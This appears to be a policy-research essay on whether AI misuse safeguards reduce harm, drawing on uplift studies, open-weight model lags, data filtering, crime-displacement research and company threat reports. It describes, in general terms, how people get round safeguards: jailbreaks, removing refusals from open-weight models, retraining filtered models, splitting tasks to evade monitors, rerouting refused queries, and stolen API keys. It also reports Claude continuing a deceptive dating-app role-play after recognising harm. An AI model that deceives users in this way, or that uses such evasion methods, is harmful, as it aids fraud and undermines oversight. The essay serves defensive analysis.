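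Other studies compare responses instead of people. In *ABC-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every request in the most sensitive task, even though the researchers worded it to hide its purpose. A user who gave up after the refusals would get no help with the task, but someone with a jailbreak might get the model's full help. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tried to measure what safeguards remove from the answers of biology assistants. Almost all the effect it could measure came from refusals by the company's own model, and extra safeguards added afterwards contributed nothing. Its automated scoring failed a check on new responses, so the study could not establish how much dangerous content the safeguards had removed.

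The full comparison is likely missing in part because it would be expensive. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a laboratory project without AI and 7 percent complete it with a model that has no safeguards, which is roughly the 1.4-fold effect Hong and colleagues estimated. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Measuring how much of the difference safeguards remove would take even more people.

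Computer-based tasks are more practical. If success rose from 5 to 17 percent, as accuracy did in Zhang and colleagues' study, a study would need about 100 people per group to detect the increase and about 520 per group to detect that safeguards had halved it. The people using the protected model would have to be allowed to look for jailbreaks, and the developer would have to ban accounts as it normally does.

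People given a safeguarded model could even do worse than people with no model. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plausible but wrong answer may deter misusers better than a refusal, because after a refusal they know to look elsewhere. If so, safeguards could prevent more harm than the model would have added, but false answers would also mislead honest users whom the system mistook for criminals.

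## Can determined people get the same help elsewhere?

Critics' strongest argument against safeguards is that a person refused by one chatbot can try something else. They argue that the people who would do the most harm are also the most willing to look for another source of help, so safeguards mostly change which source those people use.

R₀, the harm people would do if the model did not exist, includes harm they would do with help from other models, books or accomplices. When people have good alternatives, R₀ is close to R₁, the harm they would do with an unprotected model, so safeguards can prevent little. In the example with 1,000 misusers, the benefit of the safeguards halved when half of the blocked people found help elsewhere.

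### A less protected provider

The simplest alternative is another company's chatbot. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a small fraction of the minimum cost it calculated for the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists who fail with one model could "shop around" for another. Someone who tries several equally capable models only has to beat the weakest safeguards. If finding a universal jailbreak takes seven hours for one such model, five hours for another and 30 minutes for a third, the first two models' safeguards make no difference to someone who uses the third.

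The leading companies' models differed little in capability in spring 2026, which weakens one argument for safeguards, that a person who switches to a less protected model may get worse help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, and their margins of error overlapped almost completely. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but a person GPT-5.5 refused could have switched to the less protected Gemini and lost little general ability.

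The reply is stronger when one company is well ahead in a subject. For example, another company's model can replace GPT-6 Astra's restricted hacking help only if it is as good at hacking. A misuser may also gain little by switching models for help with biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in its main comparison, although its grading may have missed some.

Timm and colleagues conclude that every leading model needs strong protection, because attackers look for the least protected model. A common minimum standard would strengthen that model's protection. In the example with three models, doubling the seven hours to 14 changes nothing for a person who tries all three, while raising the 30 minutes to five hours makes that person's task ten times as long. But a voluntary standard binds only the companies that adopt it, and no standard can add monitoring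 to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Open-weight models

Among the alternatives, Rescorla and other sceptics stress open-weight models most. When someone runs one on their own computer, no company can filter their requests, notice a pattern in them or close an account, and the person can undo the model's training to refuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

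Removing a model's refusals once took an expert, but software now automates most of the process. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the model-sharing website Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had altered in one common way to stop them refusing, up from about 600 in 2024. The count doesn't show how many people use these models or what they use them for. Davies says his team has seen much less progress on safeguards for models that attackers can alter directly.

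How much a misuser gains therefore depends mainly on how good open-weight models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time since the best closed models first reached the same ability.

| Estimate | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
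| AI Security Institute, hacking | Models tested by July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading model between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model had to outscore the earlier leading model, the lag would be six months.

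Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, though this matters less for misuse because the public can't use those models.

The AI Security Institute measured hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On multi-step simulated attacks, it matched a model released just under seven months earlier, though the Institute has fewer of these tests and treats them as weaker evidence. Safeguards hardly affected either comparison. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 also cost about half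 as much to run as the closed models it matched.

Epoch's estimate rose by a month, while the Institute's fell by two or three. The two organisations measure different abilities in different ways, so their estimates together don't show whether open-weight models are catching up or falling behind. The Institute also warns that its result can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

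An average lag can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. The Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the target program runs, while the best models did so for about 20.

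The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the difference in scores approximates what a hacker loses by using Kimi K3 instead of a fully jailbroken American model. That loss is substantial, but Kimi K3 still finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. If that rate held, someone who ran it ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts.

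Open-weight developers can at least measure the risk before they release a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes retraining the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company rated below its threshold for high biological risk. But such a test doesn't measure the risk from later models. By April 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had overtaken o3 on Epoch's general index, with 151.6 points to o3's 147.3.

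### What a delay buys

If an open-weight model will offer the same help within months, a safeguard on a closed model mostly delays access to that help. How useful the delay is depends on what people do in the meantime.

Suppose a new hacking ability would let criminals break into 100 organisations a month, and safeguards stop them from using it for five months, until an open-weight model has the same ability. The safeguards prevent 500 break-ins during the delay. If defenders do nothing in those months, the safeguards prevent no break-ins after that. If defenders use the delay to repair 60 percent of the weaknesses, there will be 40 break-ins a month instead of 100 once the open-weight model is available. A jailbreak that becomes public after two months would shorten the delay to two months.

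The delay also restarts with each more capable closed model. As long as this delay persists and safeguards hold, people seeking to misuse AI stay several months behind defenders who can use the latest models. The AI Security Institute describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations strengthen their basic security and adopt AI-based defences.

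Large software companies benefit most from a five-month delay, since they can use the latest model to find flaws, fix them and send the fixes to customers. A small hospital that installs updates a year late gets little from it. Defenders also need models that will help them. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack and refused to help, so the company used open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing in part that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

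A delay of a few months helps much less against biological weapons. Governments authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast. In a few months, defenders could improve disease surveillance or checks on DNA orders, but they could not develop and distribute a vaccine against a threat they had only just learned about. The Institute's lag applies only to hacking, and Epoch's index does not measure biological weapons ability separately, so the lag in biology may differ from both.

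### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Since people can remove an open-weight model's refusals, some researchers have tried removing the dangerous knowledge instead. They usually do this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering material about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. A first filter searched every document for terms linked to such threats. The researchers then either removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training data, or had a classifier recheck some of them and restore harmless ones. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

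Researchers retrained the filtered models on biology papers to try to restore the knowledge left out of their original training data. Earlier safeguards, added after a model had already learned the material, usually failed within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this as ten times the resistance of the best earlier safeguards. It also reports that most leading developers already use some basic filtering.

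However, a very small cost is still small after a tenfold increase. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. This estimate assumes that someone has suitable data and knows how to retrain a language model, which is not true of many misusers.

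Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that people may be able to recover abilities that developers tried to filter out of biological models.

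Newer methods may be harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. Restoring the ability took over 20 times as much retraining text as after filtering alone. They tested this on medical knowledge in a model with a billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight models. If the cost of retraining also rose 20-fold, a $50 bill would become $1,000, which a determined person could still pay.

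Only one skilled person has to restore the knowledge that filtering kept out of a model, because they can then post the altered model online for novices to download for free. People have already posted thousands of models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Filtering therefore protects best when few people have both the data and the skill to restore the knowledge, and those few don't want to share the result.

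Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions well when given the relevant passage. A second safeguard blocked this, but a combination of attacks got past every defence they tested.

### Splitting the task

A person can also divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, or give the parts to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can combine models to produce harmful results even when each model is safe by itself. Better refusal training does not solve this, because the leading model never receives a request it ought to refuse.

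Splitting a project takes expertise that a novice often lacks, because someone has to know what the parts are, judge each answer and put the pieces together. In the covert government test, trained investigators assembled the plans themselves. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that software can now do part of this work. An open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises on its own, but 37 to 40 percent when it could delegate parts to a stronger model that did not know the overall aim. The need for expertise is therefore becoming a weaker barrier to hacking. A model can also plan the work for a weapon that has to be built by hand, but somebody still has to do the physical steps.

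The other reply is that developers can look for the pattern across accounts. An ordinary monitor reads one conversation at a time. In tests by Brown and colleagues, such a monitor caught nearly all the harmful projects that stayed within one conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread across several accounts. Their new monitor works in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for how suspicious it looks.
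2. The system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other accounts.
3. If a group collects enough mildly suspicious requests, the system passes it on for closer review.
4. A language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

The new monitor caught the divided projects about 30 percent earlier and added almost no delay to about 99 percent of requests. After two months of red-teaming, the researchers found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts on different accounts.

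Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among at most 100 times as many harmless conversations, and found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. A large chatbot company may have millions of harmless conversations for each dangerous one. The monitor also covers only the accounts of the company that runs it. If a person sends the harmless parts of a task to one company and does the harmful part with an open-weight model at home, no company has the complete pattern.

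### Books, websites and human experts

People could learn dangerous things long before chatbots existed. GAO found no new information in the chatbots' answers, and novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks about as often without AI as with it. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on a search tool to find harmful information probably gives limited extra help, since a person could use the search tool directly.

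Uplift trials already account for most of the help available elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues let their comparison group use the internet, so the gain they measured is help that people did not get from websites in the time they had. Reducing that gain again because the internet exists would count the internet twice. Someone with months to study might eventually make up the difference, but many people would give up first.

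These trials did not compare AI with help from a human expert, who could be much more useful than a chatbot, particularly for hands-on work. But someone planning harm has to find an expert and pay or persuade them, and the expert may refuse or call the police. A model is valuable to a lone novice partly because it removes the need for an accomplice.

### Do blocked offenders always go elsewhere?

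Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. Critics of locks, cameras and other physical barriers used to argue that a blocked thief would rob someone else. Researchers call it displacement when a blocked offender switches to another target, tool or method.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. It had moved in 26 percent of them, while in 27 percent crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. Thirteen evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved nearby, and the amount that moved was usually smaller.

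The 26 percent is a share of observations, so it does not mean that about a quarter of blocked offenders went elsewhere. Researchers also usually look for displacement in neighbouring areas, so they would miss a burglar who took up online fraud. Even so, if blocked offenders always went elsewhere, displacement should have appeared far more often and cancelled most of the gains.

A barrier can deter many thieves even if it is easy to get around. In 1980, West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. A thief without a helmet now risked attracting the police, but could avoid this by bringing one. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott found in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989) that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to about 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same period, and bicycle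 thefts were lower at the end than at the start. Many thieves had apparently stolen motorcycles when they happened to see a chance, and having to plan ahead by bringing a helmet was enough to put them off.

Car theft shows that a security measure can push crime onto the targets it doesn't cover. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. A market in which only some chatbots are well protected resembles the British case, which supports the case for a common minimum standard.

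### When suppliers adapt

Barriers have worked less well against people who make a living from crime. In 1995, the US government shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make illegal methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and admissions were close to theirs within 18 months, as producers found other supplies.

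These producers eventually got around the controls, which critics can cite as proof that determined people do, but thousands of people stayed out of hospital in the meantime. The episode resembles the open-weight lag, in which a safeguard prevents harm until suppliers offer a substitute. Individual drug users did not have to find a new source of precursors, because dealers did it for all their customers. Similarly, a would-be hacker does not need to know how to strip the safeguards from a model if somebody else gives away or sells the result.

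### The dispute over money-laundering rules

Rules against money laundering resemble AI safeguards more closely. They require banks to check customers' identities, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities, much as AI companies check users and monitor conversations. Criminals can avoid these checks by using cash, foreign banks or professional launderers.

Anti-money-laundering rules accomplish very little, judged by the money that authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, probably about 0.2 percent. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates the rules' effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent and argues that banks spend over a hundred times more on compliance than authorities recover.

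But recovered money is a poor measure of prevention. If the rules deterred every criminal from using banks, authorities would recover nothing from bank accounts, and the rules would appear useless. The figures also leave out crimes that people abandoned because they could not hide the profits, and the extra fees that others paid to launderers. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* that governments have never collected the evidence needed to tell whether the system works. Neither side can therefore show how much laundering would happen without the rules.

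AI companies face the same problem when they publish counts of blocked requests or banned accounts. A rise could mean better filters or more attempts at misuse, and neither count includes people who never tried. The price of getting around a control is somewhat more informative. If launderers charge more after a new rule, the rule has probably made their work harder. Similarly, a higher cost per jailbreak suggests better safeguards. But a price does not show how many people refuse to pay it or what the others do next.

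### What carries over to AI

The helmet fines are good evidence about casual misusers. If having to bring a helmet was too much trouble for many motorcycle thieves, a refusal would probably stop many people who type a harmful request out of anger or curiosity. The methamphetamine market is a better guide to organised fraud and hacking, where profits pay for new tools and a few suppliers can serve many customers.

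Neither comparison accounts for how easily people can switch models. A car thief who turns to burglary needs different skills and takes different risks, but a person can type the same question into a second chatbot within a minute. Digital tools also cost almost nothing to copy, so one person's way around a safeguard can spread faster than a new supply of chemicals. Both differences make displacement more likely with AI than the crime studies suggest.

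The open-weight models available to a blocked hacker also improve every few months, whereas bicycles did not become better substitutes for motorcycles during the German theft study. A finding of little displacement from a closed model could therefore soon be out of date. But a person who switches today often gets a worse tool, as Kimi K3's results on the hardest hacking tasks show, so some displaced attacks would fail or do less damage.

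The crime studies offer the least guidance on mass-casualty attacks. They cover offences such as theft and burglary, which happen often enough for researchers to count them before and after a measure is introduced. So few people attempt mass murder with biological weapons that no comparable study could detect a change. Motorcycle thieves' reaction to a fine also doesn't show how persistent those few people would be.

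Researchers could measure displacement for more common forms of misuse, such as fraud, if companies shared information. A company can count the people its model refuses, but it can't tell how many of them then get the same help from another company's chatbot or from a model on their own computer. Companies could identify some of the people who switch chatbots by comparing records. To learn much about people who use a model on their own computer, researchers would need police investigations or surveys of people who admit to offending.

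## What does the record of real misuse show?

Chatbot companies can see more misuse of their products than anyone else, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of what they find in threat reports. To judge from a case whether safeguards help, a reader needs to know what the person wanted, whether the model refused, whether the person got past the refusal, and whether the model's help made a difference. The reports usually describe people's aims in detail but rarely include enough information to judge how much the model helped.

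### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to spy on organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first signs of suspicious activity to mid-September. The company calls the hackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. According to The Hacker News (2025), they tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases.

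The hackers manipulated Claude into carrying out attacks it should have refused. Monitoring detected them, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic then banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

It is less clear how much Claude's help mattered. *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Underhill, 2025) reports that AI did up to 90 percent of the intrusion work. If staff time had been the hackers' only limit, the same number of people could have attacked up to ten times as many targets. But a state can hire more hackers, and Claude's share of the work doesn't show how many break-ins would have failed without it.

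These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it polices them well. After the company published more cases in September 2026, The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's claims although nobody can verify them. The same objection applies to GTG-1002. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, for example, relies on Anthropic's report for the claim that AI agents got into major technology companies.

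Outsiders can check parts of the September 2026 report. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole data through hotel wifi, and notes that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July. Anthropic also links one surveillance company to a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories exposed in 2023. These two outside reports make it more likely that the operations were real, but neither measured what Claude contributed.

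### Extortion

The September 2026 report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

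Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude refused any of the criminals' requests, but it clearly helped them a lot. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic believes AI increased both the speed and the scale of such crimes, but acknowledges that criminals were already searching the internet for weak systems and extorting their owners before they had AI, and that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The report doesn't include an estimate of how many victims the same people would have had without Claude.

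Bans were less effective here because the criminals also stole access to Claude. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with API keys, codes that identify the customer. The criminals stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate case, a political hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Checking customers' identities doesn't stop someone who is using a legitimate customer's key.

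### Fraud without a jailbreak

A Chinese app studio used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised the personas as real humans, and these people paid to keep talking to them. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

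The studio therefore did not need a jailbreak, and neither did the senders of fraudulent emails in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. In a few cases, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

Claude's help probably mattered a great deal to this business, because the studio sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. If a paid writer could send 1,000 messages a day, the studio would have needed about 170 of them. It still hired people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make. Anthropic doesn't say how much money users lost.

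OpenAI's fraud cases also involve familiar crimes. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI began investigating the network after a tip from WhatsApp. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another network that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia.

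OpenAI (2025) concluded that people who misuse its models "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and gain no new offensive abilities from the models. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also describes the later cases as following long-standing tactics. This is only partly reassuring, since a fraudster who works faster can reach more victims.

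### After a refusal

Several of Anthropic's cases show what people did when Claude refused to help.

| User | What Claude refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware developer | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Got help with smaller parts of the work |
| Student at a Chinese police academy | A report on monitoring and controlling dissent | Got guidance on "controlling" ten named citizens from a later request |
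| Company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Parts of the work, including material for political defamation | Negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform |
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Attributed the claims to anonymous sources |
| Chinese operative recruiting informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Still got translations and recruitment messages |

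In most of these cases, Claude refused the most harmful request but helped with other parts of the project. Those refusals could still protect someone. The propagandist, for example, could not get Claude to name people as militants. Only the police academy case shows a user getting past a refusal and obtaining something about as harmful as what Claude had refused, so counting all of these cases as bypasses would exaggerate how badly the safeguards failed.

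OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports similar partial refusals. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. When another user asked for a system to monitor online opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but no ideas for collecting it.

### When the help changed little

Influence operations, which spread political messages while hiding who is behind them, show that people can get a model's help and still achieve little. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for about 70 fake news sites. Most of this content attracted little visible interest. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build a real audience, but many influence operations attract little interest even without a ban, so the ban may not be the reason this one did.

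Researchers rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, from 1 for a single community on one platform to 6 for the widest impact. In October 2026, OpenAI rated an operation 5 for the first time. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the organisers tricked people in Latin America into working for a fake research centre, and that politicians in several countries probably commented publicly as a result. But the organisers used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). The most successful operation OpenAI had disrupted may therefore have owed little of its success to ChatGPT.

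The organisers also asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. OpenAI could not confirm all the activities described in the organisers' reports. People who misuse AI have reasons to exaggerate their success to whoever pays them, so their own documents are weak evidence of harm.

### Weapons and dangerous biology

One of Anthropic's biology cases gives unusually good evidence that safeguards can limit a model's help. In May 2026, the company found a researcher abroad using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early, but it can also help them create one. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of research, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help with data,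 study design and ideas.

This is a loss of quality caused by a safeguard, which R₂ is meant to capture. But Anthropic made the judgement itself, and it does not claim that the researcher meant any harm. The protection was also narrow. In about an hour, another user got the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the application focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

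Two other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms with little interference. Anthropic says its classifier worked as intended, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The company concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology help only to users it has checked.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon, but can't tell whether the refusals contributed to that. The members already had expertise and hardware, and might have failed with an unrestricted model too.

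### Violent attacks

Timm and colleagues state that lone attackers have used AI models to plan mass shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used AI models in combat and everyday operations. Such misuse is discovered differently from misuse by hackers, because police may search an attacker's devices after an attack even if the AI company noticed nothing.

On January 1, 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger blew up a rented Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives beforehand. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him already public information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. Neither statement mentioned a jailbreak. If the information was as easy to find as OpenAI said, a refusal might have delayed him only a little. But a company under scrutiny has a reason to describe its model's help as ordinary,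 and a search engine might not have answered his questions as directly.

### Coming back after a ban

The clearest account of people returning after a ban involves a platform that gave virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve covert access to Claude. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better able to evade immunity. Anthropic investigated, banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that connected them to Claude. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

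The operator also changed the platform so that another company's more permissive model received the biology questions Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, and a test of the new system failed if those questions reached Claude. This is direct evidence of displacement. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

Others prepared for bans. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in the largest campaign it has found to copy its models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Such copying can enable misuse because the copy can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

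OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably run from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that misusers may use different models at different stages of their work. Companies can sometimes catch these misusers by sharing information. After OpenAI told Anthropic about misusers who had returned to OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found and removed a political campaign in Kenya.

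Some people who misuse AI don't switch to the models that are hardest to police. OpenAI says China's covert online operations favour Chinese open-weight models running on local computers, but the two Chinese operations it exposed in June 2026 used ChatGPT through services that hid their location. OpenAI doesn't know why. Perhaps ChatGPT was better or more convenient, in which case losing access would have hindered the operators.

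### What the companies count

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that it had studied 30 influence operations by October 2026. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Those accounts belong to campaigns to copy OpenAI's models, so the figure does not measure fraud, hacking or weapons research.

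A count of networks doesn't show how many people were involved or how much harm they did. Anthropic banned 16 accounts in one Iranian surveillance case and one account in each of several others. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were behind the Russian and Iranian operations it reported in October 2026.

The word "disrupted" can also overstate what a company achieved. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses it to mean banning every account it could link to the people involved, which it says shut down the whole operation. Yet it has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local AI models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but left the system working.

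### What the reports can't show

An AI company's case studies of misuse leave out people who give up after a refusal, people the company fails to notice, and people who use open-weight models at home. The company also chooses which of the remaining cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel.

This selection can hide how well safeguards work. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model. If the safeguards stop 900 of them, the company might notice half of the other 100 and publish the ten most striking cases. If the safeguards stop nobody, it might notice 500 people and still publish ten cases. Readers would see ten successful misusers either way. The total number of bans would differ, but readers could interpret it only if they knew what share of misusers the company notices.

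A systematic search is more informative than a selection of striking cases. Anthropic did one on a small scale, examining 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how common worrying work is among the users Anthropic identified, but it doesn't show how many others it missed or how many gave up.

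A lack of reported cases also doesn't necessarily mean that safeguards worked. Only one of Anthropic's September 2026 cases, a copying campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the December-to-August period covered, and could not use the Mythos models at all.

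### Who appears in the record

Most published cases involve skilled or well-funded people, such as state hackers, professional criminals and working scientists. Casual misusers rarely appear, probably because a person who gives up after one harmful request makes an uninteresting case study. The reports therefore contain little evidence about the people safeguards seem most likely to stop.

The record of misuse occasionally includes motivated people without much skill. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company now says elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills. Anthropic's evidence for this is mixed. Two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates, but one had already interned at a security company. Anthropic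 also doesn't report how much skill the hacker who attacked European parties had before using Claude.

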